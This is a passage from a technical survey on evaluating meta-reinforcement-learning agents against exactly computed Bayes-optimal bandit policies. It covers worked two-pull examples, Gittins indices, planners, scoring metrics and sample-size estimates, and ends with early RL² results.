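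The same recursion can evaluate other policies if the program averages *Q* over the arms, weighted by the policy's probability of pulling each one, instead of taking the maximum. Jacko recommends this over simulation because the result has no sampling error. The method works directly for policies that depend only on the counts, such as Thompson sampling. A neural network's choices may also depend on the order of the outcomes, so researchers usually have to estimate its return by simulation.

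With Gaussian rewards, the posterior mean of an arm can take any real value, so the program has to approximate the continuous range of beliefs, for example with a grid. The resulting policy is exact only up to the approximation error.

### A two-pull example

Suppose one arm gives a reward of 1 with a known probability of 0.55, the other arm's reward probability has a Beta(1, 1) prior, and the agent has two pulls without discounting. Backward induction starts with the last pull, where the best choice is the arm with the higher mean.

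| Record of the unknown arm | Known arm pays | Unknown arm pays | Best value of the last pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not tried | 0.5500 | 0.5000 | 0.5500 |
| One success | 0.5500 | 0.6667 | 0.6667 |
| One failure | 0.5500 | 0.3333 | 0.5500 |

The first pull has two options. Pulling the known arm earns 0.55 and leaves the unknown arm untried, for a total of 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.1000. Pulling the unknown arm earns 0.5, and a success or a failure follows with equal probability, so the total is

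$$0.5+\tfrac12(0.6667)+\tfrac12(0.55)=1.1083.$$

The Bayes-optimal policy therefore tries the unknown arm first, stays with it after a success, and switches after a failure. The greedy policy pulls the known arm twice and earns 1.1000.

Thompson sampling, which is the ideal end point of DPT on bandits, draws a payoff rate for the unknown arm from the belief and pulls that arm if the draw exceeds 0.55. On the first pull this happens with probability 0.45. There are two cases to work through:

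- If it pulls the known arm first, it earns 0.55 and its belief stays the same. The second pull earns 0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.5275, for a total of 1.0775.
- If it pulls the unknown arm first, it earns 0.5. After a success, it repeats that arm with probability 1 − 0.55² = 0.6975 and earns an expected 0.6314. After a failure, it repeats the arm with probability 0.45² = 0.2025 and earns an expected 0.5061. The total is 0.5 + ½(0.6314 + 0.5061) = 1.0688.

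Weighting the cases by 0.55 and 0.45 gives 1.0736. Thompson sampling does worse than the greedy policy here because on the last pull, when new information is no longer useful, it sometimes chooses the arm with the lower mean. The ranking would reverse in a long episode, because the greedy policy would still earn 0.55 per pull, while Thompson sampling would learn which arm is better and approach an average of 0.65.

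### The Gittins index

Backward induction over all arms together becomes impractical as arms are added, because each arm multiplies the number of states. John Gittins found a class of bandits in which one can analyse each arm alone. In this analysis, a player has only one arm and can retire at any time to receive a fixed reward λ at every later step. If λ is high, the player should retire immediately, and if it is low, the player should pull the arm at least once. The Gittins index is the value of λ at which the two choices are equally good.

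This gives a formula. Let τ be the time at which the player retires, chosen by a rule that uses only what the player has seen. Retiring at once is worth λ/(1−γ). Pulling until τ and then retiring is worth the discounted rewards up to τ plus the discounted payments afterwards. Setting the two equal and choosing the best retirement rule gives the definition used by Villar, Bowden and Wason (2015), in *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials*:

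$$G(b)=\sup_{\tau\ge1}\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^t r_t\mid b\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^t\mid b\big]}.$$

The index is the highest average reward per discounted step that the player can get from the arm by stopping at the right time. It is at least as high as the arm's current mean, because stopping after one pull achieves that mean. It is usually higher, because the player can continue after good results and stop after bad ones.

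Villar and colleagues give index values for a discount factor of 0.99. An untried arm with a uniform prior has a mean of 0.5 and an index of 0.8699. Arms with Beta(2, 2) and Beta(4, 4) posteriors have the same mean, but their indices fall to 0.7844 and 0.6952 because the player has less left to learn about them. An arm with a lower mean can also have a higher index. Beta(2, 3) has a mean of 0.4 and an index of 0.6726, while Beta(6, 6) has a mean of 0.5 and an index of 0.6504.

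Always pulling the arm with the highest index is Bayes-optimal under these conditions:

- The agent pulls one arm at a time, and the arms are independent, so a pull changes the belief about that arm only.
- An arm that the agent does not pull stays exactly as it was.
- Play continues forever, and each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by the same factor γ.

Constant discounting matters because it keeps an arm's index the same while the agent pulls other arms, even though ten steps of waiting multiply the value of the arm's future rewards by γ¹⁰. In an episode with a fixed end, those ten steps also leave ten fewer pulls for the arm, which changes how much the agent can still gain from it. Independence fails in the linear bandits described earlier, where pulling one arm gives information about others, and in gridworlds, where each move changes which cells the agent can reach next.

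When the conditions hold, the policy takes much less computation, because all arms can share one table of indices and the work of computing it does not depend on the number of arms. The computation still has to truncate the infinite horizon. Villar and colleagues do so at 750 steps, by which time a reward has less than a thousandth of its original weight.

### What the index costs in a finite episode

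Mikulik and colleagues used Gittins indices as the reference for two-armed bandits with 20 pulls and a discount factor of 0.95. The discounting is geometric, as the optimality theorem requires, but the theorem also assumes endless play, so it does not apply to these episodes. In an index calculated for endless play, rewards after the twentieth pull have 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of the total weight, so a policy based on that index explores partly to gain rewards that the agent will never collect.

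A simple argument limits the loss when both arms have uniform priors. The index rule is optimal for endless play, so anything it loses to the best 20-pull policy in the first 20 pulls it must make up afterwards. Those later pulls have a total weight of 0.95²⁰/0.05, or about 7.2. Even an agent that knew the better arm would average only 2/3 per pull. A player who followed the best 20-pull policy and then stayed with whichever arm looked better would average at least 0.583 on the later pulls, because that is the expected mean of the better-looking arm after a single pull, and more information can only raise it. The loss is therefore at most 7.2 × (0.667 − 0.583), or about 0.6, when no policy can earn more than 8.6 in the episode. The real loss should be considerably smaller, because 20 pulls reveal much more than one. For the Bernoulli bandits, however, backward induction over 10,626 states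 would have given the exact optimal policy and made this estimate unnecessary.

There is also an index designed for finite episodes. Kaufmann (2016), in *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation*, describes it as the highest price per pull worth paying for the right to pull an arm up to *r* times and stop at will. For an arm with a uniform prior and two pulls left, the player buys one pull and buys another only if the first succeeds. The price λ at which this breaks even satisfies

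$$\big(\tfrac12-\lambda\big)+\tfrac12\big(\tfrac23-\lambda\big)=0,$$

so λ = 5/9, or about 0.556. This is just above 0.55, and the index rule therefore makes the correct first choice in the two-pull example. Lattimore (2015), in *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits*, notes that the finite-horizon index is always exactly optimal when there are two arms and the agent knows one of them, a result that goes back to 1956.

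With two unknown arms, the index rule can be suboptimal, and Lattimore gives an example with only two pulls. Rewards are Gaussian with variance 1. The belief about the first arm's mean is centred on 0 with variance 1, and the belief about the second arm's mean is centred on ν with variance 1/2. The index rule chooses the second arm first when ν exceeds about 0.082, but the Bayes-optimal policy does so only when ν exceeds about 0.116. The loss is largest just above the index rule's threshold, where the expected total reward is 0.325 when starting with the first arm and 0.290 when starting with the second. The index rule therefore loses about 0.035, or 11% of the optimal return.

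Typical losses appear to be much smaller. Kaufmann compared the finite-horizon index rule with the exact optimum on two-armed Bernoulli bandits with uniform priors, using a million simulated runs and episodes of up to 70 pulls, and found that their average regret was very close. Lattimore found the two policies almost indistinguishable in short episodes with two Gaussian arms. An index rule is therefore a reasonable reference for showing that an agent performs roughly as well as the optimum, but not for interpreting differences of a percent or less, because its own error might be that large.

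### When an exact solution is out of reach

Most problems have neither a small table of counts nor an index. A problem's structure can still make the computation easier, as on the board with the hidden goal, where the belief is the set of cells the agent has not yet searched. Otherwise, researchers can approximate the Bayes-optimal policy by planning from the current belief.

*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* introduced the best-known method of this kind, Bayes-Adaptive Monte Carlo Planning (BAMCP). Before each real action, BAMCP runs many simulations. In each one, it samples a task from the current belief, simulates a sequence of actions in that task, and stores the results in a tree that branches on actions and observations. Within the tree, it favours actions that did well in earlier simulations but also tries those it has rarely used.

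Posterior sampling acts as if a drawn task were the true one, whereas BAMCP's simulated player chooses actions from the simulated history alone, without knowing which task the planner drew. The average result at each branch of BAMCP's search tree therefore reflects all the tasks consistent with that history, weighted by their posterior probabilities, and includes the benefit of learning. As the number of simulations grows, the estimated values approach the Bayes-optimal ones. With a limited number of simulations, rare but important discoveries may hardly appear in the tree, and the planner will then undervalue the actions that lead to them.

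de Vries and colleagues use another planner, based on sequential Monte Carlo. It runs a population of simulated futures in parallel and repeatedly replaces the less promising ones with copies of the more promising ones. Their method also trains a neural network to approximate the belief, which makes it usable when exact Bayesian updating is impossible. As a reference for scoring other agents, such a planner has a drawback. Its belief is itself the product of meta-training, so it may contain the same errors as the agent under test.

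The planner's own return is a lower bound on the Bayes-optimal return, and the return of an agent that knows the task is the upper bound mentioned earlier:

$$J(\pi_{\text{plan}})\;\le\;J(\pi^{*})\;\le\;\sum_{\tau}p(\tau)\max_{\pi}J_{\tau}(\pi),$$

where J_τ(π) is the expected return of policy π in task τ. The two-pull example illustrates how informative these limits are. An informed agent earns 0.65125 per pull, or 1.3025 in total. Suppose someone had only this bound and the greedy policy as a crude planner, and wanted to score Thompson sampling with its return of 1.0736. The return gap would have to lie between 0.026 and 0.229. The true gap is 0.035.

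If a planner reliably earns more than the agent, the agent is not Bayes-optimal, and its return falls short of the optimal return by at least the difference. If the agent earns more, the planner is not optimal, but the agent's own shortfall remains unknown. The shortfall is also unknown when their returns are equal, because both may miss the same opportunities for reward. The agent's return can be shown to be near-optimal only if it is close to the upper bound on the optimal return.

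In long episodes, reporting reward as a percentage of the upper bound can obscure large differences in the quality of exploration. For two arms with uniform priors, Jacko calculated that the Bayes-optimal policy has a regret of about 5 over 3,000 pulls, in which an informed agent expects 2,000 successes. An agent with ten times this regret would still collect 97.5% of the informed agent's reward.

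Standard bandit algorithms are not a safe substitute for the missing reference either, because an agent could beat ordinary UCB by a wide margin and still be far from optimal. Jacko computed the exact regret of several rules for four pairs of payoff rates and episodes of 120 to 2,400 pulls. Compared with the Bayes-optimal policy, common versions of UCB had five to ten times the regret, and a version with a specially tuned bonus had up to about twice the regret.

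### Ties between optimal actions

The Bayes-optimal return is unique, but often more than one policy achieves it. If both arms of a bandit have the same prior, either is an optimal first pull. In the two-pull example, the two arms would tie as first pulls if the known arm paid with probability 5/9 instead of 0.55, because either would then give an expected total of 10/9. Choosing randomly between tied actions, with any probabilities, is also optimal.

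A reference table should list every optimal action in each state. If it listed only one, an agent that broke two-way ties at random would be marked wrong on about half of them. Jacko's program stores a separate code for states in which both arms are optimal. Mikulik and colleagues avoid the problem on bandits by comparing rewards instead of action probabilities, because all optimal policies have the same expected return.

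Rounding can hide ties, because a computer stores fractions such as 5/9 only approximately and two equal values may come out slightly different. The program can treat actions as tied when their values differ by less than a small tolerance, or use exact fractions when the episode is short. The tolerance has to be well below any difference that matters. In the two-pull example, a tolerance of 0.01 would create a false tie, because the best first pull is ahead by only 0.0083.

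Jacko reports a 1972 theorem about two independent Bernoulli arms without discounting. If an arm is optimal and its pull succeeds, that arm is the only optimal choice for the next pull. An agent that plays optimally can therefore face a tie between the arms only on its first pull or after a failure. The theorem also provides a quick check on a new program, because any table that violates it contains a mistake.

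Two optimal agents that break an early tie differently will see different histories, so comparing their actions at the same time step would suggest a disagreement even though neither has made an error. Each choice must instead be compared with the optimal actions for the state the agent reached. Backward induction makes this possible because it computes the optimal actions for every state, including those an optimal policy would never enter.

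### Matching the horizon and the discount

Even an exactly computed reference policy can be wrong for an agent if it uses a different discount factor from the one used in training. In the two-pull example with a discount factor γ, starting with the unknown arm is worth 0.5 + 0.6083γ and starting with the known arm is worth 0.55 + 0.55γ. The unknown arm is better only if γ is above 6/7, or about 0.857. An agent trained with γ = 0.8 would therefore be right to pull the known arm first, but this would look like a failure to explore if the agent were compared with an undiscounted reference.

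Using the wrong horizon can cause a larger loss. Suppose the known arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8, and the reference policy for two undiscounted pulls uses the infinite-horizon indices for γ = 0.99. The untried arm's index is 0.8699, which is above 0.8, so the policy pulls that arm first. After a success the index rises to 0.9102 and the policy pulls the same arm again. After a failure it falls to 0.7005 and the policy switches to the known arm. The expected total reward is 0.5 + ½(0.667) + ½(0.8) = 1.233, compared with 1.6 for pulling the known arm twice. An agent that had learned the correct policy would therefore score 0.367 higher than the reference on average.

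The mismatch can also have the opposite effect. Jacko notes that discounted indices tend to explore too little when the objective is the undiscounted reward of a finite episode, because discounting understates how long the agent can use what it learns.

The comparison by Mikulik and colleagues contains a small mismatch of this kind. They trained their bandit agents on discounted reward, but their formula for the difference in behaviour adds up rewards without discounting, so an agent that is optimal for its training objective may not have the highest undiscounted total. They also show agents trained on 20-step episodes running for 30 steps. The exact policy for 30 pulls would be a demanding standard for these runs, because it may explore on pulls 15 to 20 to improve the last ten, which training on 20-step episodes never rewards.

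## Measuring the distance from the reference

Solving a bandit exactly gives the Bayes-optimal return and the value of every action after every history, so an agent can be scored by how much reward it loses or by how often it departs from the reference. These two scores can rank agents differently. In the two-pull example, where one arm gives a reward with known probability 0.55 and the other's reward probability has a uniform prior, the greedy policy chooses a suboptimal arm on 50% of its pulls and Thompson sampling on 46%, but Thompson sampling loses about four times as much reward.

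### Differences in reward

The return gap, J(π\*) − J(π̂), is the most direct measure for an agent trained on return. It equals the agent's expected regret minus that of the reference. Harmless differences, such as how the agent breaks ties, do not affect it. But it does not show where in the episode the agent loses reward, and two very different policies can have the same gap.

A gap should also be compared with the difference between optimal and random play. The optimal return is 1.108, and an agent that picks arms at random has an expected return of 1.05, which is 0.058 lower. Thompson sampling's gap of 0.0348 is only 3% of the optimal return, but it is 60% of that difference.

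For bandits, Mikulik and colleagues take the absolute value of the average reward difference over a set of episodes. This removes the sign and makes sampling noise look like distance. The average returns of two independent 500-episode runs of the optimal two-pull policy would differ by about 0.037 on average, which is more than Thompson sampling's true gap. A signed difference with a confidence interval would show that the result is compatible with zero.

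### Differences in actions and predictions

The rate of disagreement is the probability that the agent takes an action that is not optimal, averaged over a set of histories. Total variation distance compares the full action probabilities of two policies π and μ after a history *h*:

$$\mathrm{TV}(\pi,\mu\mid h)=\tfrac12\sum_a\big|\pi(a\mid h)-\mu(a\mid h)\big|.$$

The total variation distance between two policies is 0 when their action probabilities are identical and 1 when they have no action in common. If exactly one action is optimal, the distance from the reference equals the probability of disagreement. The two measures differ when the reference acts at random. For example, two independent Thompson samplers have a total variation distance of 0, but they pull different arms first in 49.5% of episodes. Total variation is therefore the better measure for a decision-pretrained transformer,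 which should ideally learn posterior sampling.

Neither measure takes account of what a disagreement costs. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, prove a one-way connection. If the possible returns span a range of *B*, then

$$|J(\pi)-J(\mu)|\le B\,\min\Big\{1,\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\mathrm{TV}(\pi,\mu\mid h_t)\big]\Big\},$$

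where π generates the histories. The proof runs both policies with the same environmental randomness and coordinates their action draws so that they agree as often as possible. Their returns can then differ only if their actions diverge at some step, and the probability of this is at most the sum of the distances.

A small total distance thus guarantees a small return gap, but the gap can also be small when the distance is large. In the two-pull example, *B* is 2, and the total distance from the optimal policy is 1 for the greedy policy and 0.91 for Thompson sampling. The bounds are therefore 2 and 1.82, while the true gaps are 0.0083 and 0.0348.

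Near-ties cause much of this mismatch. Wu and colleagues trained transformers on a task in which the agent calls tools to gather evidence before guessing a hidden answer. On a fixed set of histories, agents trained on the final reward gave optimal actions an average probability of 0.80. This rose to 0.92 on histories where the best action's value was at least 0.02 above that of every other action. The filtered result is useful as a second figure, but the filter can remove real errors. In the two-pull example, it would discard the first pull, the only one the greedy policy gets wrong.

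Softening the reference also reduces the weight of near-ties. The softened reference takes each action with probability proportional to exp(*Q*/τ), where *Q* is the action's value and τ is a small temperature. Wu and colleagues use τ = 0.02 for some of their comparisons. At that temperature, the softened reference would pull the known arm first 40% of the time in the two-pull example. An optimal agent would be at a distance of 0.40 from it on that pull, so distance from a softened reference does not measure suboptimality.

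Prediction tasks avoid the problem of ties. The agent outputs probabilities for the next observation, and the belief determines a single best prediction. Mikulik and colleagues add up the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the agent's prediction *q* to the best prediction *p* over the steps of an episode:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The KL divergence of an agent's prediction *q* from the Bayes-optimal prediction is the extra log loss the agent should expect from predicting *q*. After one success under a uniform prior, the optimal predicted probability of another success is 2/3. An agent that predicted 0.6 would have a divergence of about 0.009, using natural logarithms. The measure works poorly for actions when the reference is deterministic. The greedy policy's divergence on the first of the two pulls is infinite because it never takes the optimal action,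 although the mistake reduces expected reward by only 0.0083.

### Action-value loss

Action-value loss combines the two kinds of measure by giving each choice a cost in reward. Let *Q*\*(*h*, *a*) be the expected reward from taking action *a* after history *h* and acting optimally from then on, and let *V*\*(*h*) be the highest such value. The loss of an action is

$$L(h,a)=V^{*}(h)-Q^{*}(h,a).$$

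It is zero for every optimal action, including tied ones, and positive for all others.

The expected sum of these losses along the agent's own path is exactly the return gap. To derive this, write *h_t* for the history before step *t* and *r_t* for the reward at that step. By definition,

$$Q^{*}(h_t,a_t)=\mathbb{E}\big[r_t+V^{*}(h_{t+1})\mid h_t,a_t\big].$$

The expected loss at step *t* is therefore the expectation of *V*\*(*h_t*) − *r_t* − *V*\*(*h*_{*t*+1}). When these terms are added over the episode, each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the first and last values remain:

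$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}L(h_t,a_t)\Big]=V^{*}(h_1)-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[V^{*}(h_{T+1})\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\Big]=J(\pi^{*})-J(\pi).$$

The last step holds because *V*\* is zero at the end of the episode and equals J(π\*) at the start. With discounting, the loss at step *t* is multiplied by γ^(*t*−1). The expectation is over both the agent's actions and tasks drawn from the prior, so the identity can fail on a hand-picked set of tasks.

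In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) use the same identity, known as the performance difference lemma, to compare a learner with an expert. They point out that an expert may choose arbitrarily between equally good actions, so a learner can match its return without copying those choices. In their simulated control tasks, a method that aimed to match the expert's value collected more reward than methods that copied its actions, especially when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's.

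### Losses at each step

In the two-pull example, the greedy policy always pulls the known arm first, which has a loss of 1.1083 − 1.1000 = 0.0083. Its second pull is optimal, so its total loss is also 0.0083.

Thompson sampling pulls the known arm first with probability 0.55, which gives an expected loss of 0.0046. On the last pull, it can make three different mistakes:

| Result of the first pull | Mistake on the last pull | Loss if made | Probability in an episode | Expected loss |
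|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown arm not tried | Pulls the unknown arm | 0.0500 | 0.2475 | 0.0124 |
| Unknown arm succeeded | Switches to the known arm | 0.1167 | 0.0681 | 0.0079 |
| Unknown arm failed | Repeats the unknown arm | 0.2167 | 0.0456 | 0.0099 |

These add up to 0.0302, so the total is 0.0348, which matches the return gap. About 87% of the loss occurs on the last pull, when information has no further use.

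Comparing rewards pull by pull would be misleading. On the first pull, the greedy policy earns 0.55 and the optimal policy earns 0.50, so the greedy policy appears to be ahead at the step where it makes its only mistake. On the second pull, the greedy policy earns 0.55 and the optimal policy earns 0.6083. The differences (optimal minus greedy) of −0.05 and +0.0583 add up to the correct gap, but only the action-value loss assigns that gap to the first pull, where the mistake occurs.

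Averages can also hide a gradual decline in accuracy. Wu and colleagues trained a transformer to copy a softened Bayes-optimal policy on episodes with up to four tool calls, then tested it on longer ones. In episodes that allowed eight calls, the transformer's total variation distance from that policy averaged 0.039, but it rose from 0.024 before the first call to 0.058 after the eighth.

### How many episodes a small gap requires

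Suppose the reference return is exact and researchers estimate the agent's return by simulation. The greedy policy's total reward has a standard deviation of about 0.7 per episode, so its average over *n* episodes has a standard error of 0.7/√*n*. A gap of 0.0083 equals two standard errors when

$$n=\Big(\frac{2\times0.7}{0.00833}\Big)^2\approx 28{,}000.$$

Even with this many episodes, the estimated gap would be less than two standard errors about half the time. If researchers also simulated the reference, they would need about 60,000 episodes of each policy. The table gives the corresponding numbers for several methods.

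| What is measured | Greedy, gap 0.0083 | Thompson sampling, gap 0.0348 |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled rewards of both policies, independent seeds | 60,000 of each | 3,500 of each |
| Sampled rewards of both policies, shared seeds | 25,000 of each | 750 of each |
| Sampled rewards of the agent, exact reference return | 28,000 | 1,700 |
| Expected rewards of the agent, exact reference return | 1 | 350 |
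| Action-value losses of the agent | 1 | 9 |

Shared seeds give both policies the same tasks and the same luck. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, gives the effect on the variance of an estimated difference. If *X* and *Y* are the returns of the two policies on the same seed and there are *n* seeds, then

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{shared}}=\mathrm{Var}_{\text{independent}}-\frac{2}{n}\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y).$$

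With equal variances and a correlation of ρ, sharing seeds is equivalent to running 1/(1 − ρ) times as many episodes. It gives no benefit when ρ is zero and makes the estimate worse when ρ is negative.

The number of episodes also depends on how the policies share randomness. The figures above assume that both policies face the same payoff rate for the unknown arm and the same random number between 0 and 1 on each pull, with an arm paying if the number is below its rate. The returns of the greedy and optimal policies then have a correlation of about 0.59. If each arm instead had its own independent random numbers, sharing them would reduce the 60,000 episodes only to about 46,000. The program should also draw the agent's actions from a separate random stream, because otherwise an extra draw by one policy would change all its later payouts.

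Scoring the agent by expected reward removes the noise from individual payouts. The evaluation program has access to each arm's true rate, so it can credit the agent with that rate instead of the sampled 0 or 1. The agent still sees only the sampled reward. Mikulik and colleagues used this method in their bandit comparisons. The greedy policy always pulls the arm with a rate of 0.55, so a single episode gives its expected return exactly. Thompson sampling's score still varies because the unknown arm's rate differs between tasks and the policy chooses its arms at random.

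Action-value losses also remove most of this variation. They are an example of a general technique that researchers use to evaluate poker players from a limited number of hands. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) describes the technique, which subtracts an estimate of luck from the total reward. The luck of an outcome is the reward received plus the value of the situation that follows, minus the average of this sum over all outcomes that could have occurred. Since luck averages to zero, subtracting it doesn't change the expected result. If the values come from *V*\*, the result for each episode is the optimal return minus the agent's action-value losses. Nine episodes would be too few for a reliable confidence interval, but a few hundred would measure Thompson sampling's gap precisely.

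The technique still works when only approximate values are available, for example from a planner. The estimate of the agent's return stays unbiased, but its variance falls by less and the optimal return remains unknown. Researchers must also fix the values before they see the evaluation data. To show what can go wrong otherwise, Kim and Sandholm tuned the values on the same 10,000 poker hands they were evaluating. All 14 players then appeared to win by about twenty times what poker players consider an immense margin, which is impossible because players can only win what others lose.

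### Which histories to evaluate

The return-gap identity requires histories from the agent's own play. These histories reflect the consequences of its mistakes, but they may not test all of its abilities. In the two-pull example, the greedy policy never tries the unknown arm, so we cannot tell from its own episodes whether it would respond correctly to a success or a failure on that arm. Disagreement rates are also hard to compare between agents when each is measured on its own histories, because one agent's choices may lead it to harder decisions than another's.

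Using histories generated by the reference means that every agent is evaluated on the same decisions. The evaluation program feeds the recorded actions and rewards to each agent and records its next action probabilities. However, the sum of the action-value losses no longer equals the return gap. The optimal two-pull policy always starts with the unknown arm, and along its path Thompson sampling's losses add up to 0.0442, compared with a true gap of 0.0348, because mistakes on the last pull lose more reward once the unknown arm has been tried. In other problems, the sum can underestimate the gap. An agent that rarely leaves the optimal path but cannot recover when it does would have small losses on the reference's histories and could still collect little reward in its own episodes.

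Before testing the agent, researchers can also choose a fixed set of histories on which candidate policies disagree, as Wu and colleagues do. This is an efficient way to tell which candidate the agent resembles, because all reasonable policies agree on many ordinary decisions. However, an average over this set does not measure the gap in return, since the selected histories may be rare in actual play. Some may also be impossible for an optimal agent to reach, and training on return does not determine what the agent should do in those cases.

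### Variation between training runs

More evaluation episodes make the measurement of one trained network more precise, but they do not show what another training run would have produced. If researchers train *m* networks and evaluate each on *n* episodes, the variance of the average gap is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{episode}}^2}{mn},$$

where σ_run is the standard deviation of the true gap between networks and σ_episode is that of the measured gap between episodes. Suppose the true gaps have a standard deviation of 0.02. With five networks the standard error is then at least 0.009, larger than the greedy policy's entire gap, however many episodes the researchers run.

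Reinforcement learning has a history of misleading comparisons for this reason. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) describes ten runs of one algorithm with identical settings, split into two groups of five whose average learning curves could look as if they came from different algorithms. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports an analysis of Atari games in which comparing average scores from five runs per game gave false positives more than half the time. The survey describes the interquartile mean as a remedy. This average leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the runs, so a few extreme results have less influence.

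The interquartile mean is less suitable for testing whether a training method reaches its ideal end point. If two of ten networks never learn to explore, it leaves both out, although their failure is an important result. Mikulik and colleagues report the median of ten training runs and the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which makes such failures easier to notice. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) reports the standard error over at least five runs. A standard error describes the uncertainty of the average, and with five runs the standard deviation between individual networks is more than twice as large. With so few runs, a plot of every network's gap is more informative than either summary.

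### Sampled actions or the most probable action

A network that outputs action probabilities defines two policies, one that samples from them and one that always takes the most probable action (argmax). The two policies can have very different gaps. In the two-pull example, taking the argmax turns Thompson sampling into the greedy policy and reduces the return gap from 0.0348 to 0.0083. In a long episode, the same change could greatly increase the gap.

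The choice between the two versions can also change which of two agents looks closer to optimal. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the most probable action of the transformer trained to copy a softened Bayes-optimal policy was optimal in 98.1% of histories without near-ties, compared with 96.9% for the transformer trained on reward. But the first transformer gave optimal actions less total probability, 0.891 compared with 0.923, because the policy it copied also gave some probability to other actions.

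Agents trained on reward can keep some randomness because many training algorithms add a small bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the agent spreads its probabilities across actions. Mikulik and colleagues gave this bonus a weight of 0.003 for their bandit agents. In the two-pull example, a policy that exactly maximised reward plus such a bonus would still pull the known arm first about 6% of the time. This would lower expected reward by only 0.0005 but produce a disagreement rate of about 6% on that pull. Wu and colleagues reduce the bonus to zero over the first 30% of training, so it does not affect the final objective.

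### Reporting checklist

A comparison with a Bayes-optimal policy should report:

- the prior, horizon and discount factor used for training, for the reference and for evaluation
- the return gap with its sign and a confidence interval, next to the returns of the optimal, greedy and random policies
- the average action-value loss at each time step along the agent's own path
- any action distances, with the source of the histories and the treatment of ties
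- the number of evaluation episodes, and whether they used expected rewards or shared seeds
- the result of every training run, including failed ones
- whether the agent sampled its actions or took the most probable one, and any entropy bonus at the end of training

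## Agents trained on reward: results on exactly solved problems

On two-armed bandits with 20 pulls, recurrent networks trained on reward earn almost exactly as much as the reference policy. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, one of the first such networks had about twice the regret of its reference policy. Later experiments on a tool-selection task show that the reward signal determines which exploration strategy a network learns, even when its estimate of the hidden state hardly changes.

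### The first comparisons with bandit algorithms

In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network with 256 memory units on Bernoulli bandits whose payoff rates were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They tested every combination of 5, 10 or 50 arms with 10, 100 or 500 pulls, and compared the network with standard algorithms. They gave the Bayesian algorithms the true prior and used a separate grid search for each setting to tune every algorithm with adjustable parameters. The table gives total reward averaged over 1,000 bandits.

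| Pulls | Arms | Random | Greedy | Thompson sampling | UCB | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 5.5 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 50 | 5.1 | 6.5 | 5.2 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 5 | 49.9 | 74.8 | 74.7 | 78.0 | 78.3 | 78.7 |
| 100 | 10 | 49.9 | 77.1 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 49.8 | 78.0 | 64.5 | 84.3 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
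| 500 | 5 | 249.8 | 380.6 | 402.0 | 405.8 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
| 500 | 10 | 249.0 | 395.0 | 429.5 | 437.1 | 437.8 | 432.5 |
| 500 | 50 | 249.6 | 402.8 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

The network scored slightly higher than the Gittins index in five of the six settings with 10 or 100 pulls. This is possible because the index is optimal only when play is endless and rewards are discounted, and Duan and colleagues also had to approximate it. *A Simple Neural Attentive Meta-Learner* (2017) reused these settings and added one with 1,000 pulls and 50 arms. It explains that a trained agent can outperform the index in short episodes by exploiting sooner.

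The ten-pull results are weak evidence about exploration, because the greedy policy does almost as well as the network. Some of the differences are also noise. The greedy policy's expected total is the same with 10 arms as with 50, since ten pulls can reach at most ten arms, yet the table gives 6.6 and 6.5. An exact reference would have taken little compute in the smallest setting, where five arms and ten pulls have only 184,756 combinations of success and failure counts.

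Exploration matters much more in the 500-pull settings. With 50 arms, an agent that knew the best arm would expect about 490 successes. The Gittins index therefore has a regret of about 27 and the network about 51. The network's improvement over the greedy policy is 59% of the index's improvement with 50 arms, 83% with 5 arms and 88% with 10.

The gap with five arms is less certain than it looks in the table. The best arm's payoff rate varies so much between bandits that even an agent that always pulled it would have a standard error of about 2.2 in its average total. If each algorithm faced its own sample of bandits, the difference of 4.2 between the network and the index would be well within two standard errors. With 50 arms, the best rate is almost always close to 1, so this noise is small and the difference of 24.8 is clearly real.

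To find out why the agent fell short with 50 arms, Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to copy trajectories generated by the Gittins index. This network performed as well as the index, so it had enough memory and capacity for a better policy than reinforcement learning had found. They concluded that better reinforcement learning algorithms could close the gap.

Their training objective may also have contributed. It used a discount factor of 0.99, so a reward on the 250th pull counted about 8% as much as one on the first. The evaluation counted all rewards equally. Discounting reduces the value of exploring many arms early. Copying the index removes both the difficulty of reinforcement learning and the discounted objective, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

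The same pattern appeared on random Markov decision processes with 10 states and 5 actions, which had no exact solution. After 10 episodes, the network had collected a total reward of 156.2, compared with 150.2 for the best standard algorithm. After 100 episodes, it had fallen behind, with 1,913.7 compared with 1,973.9.

### Two arms, correlated arms and an arm worth paying for

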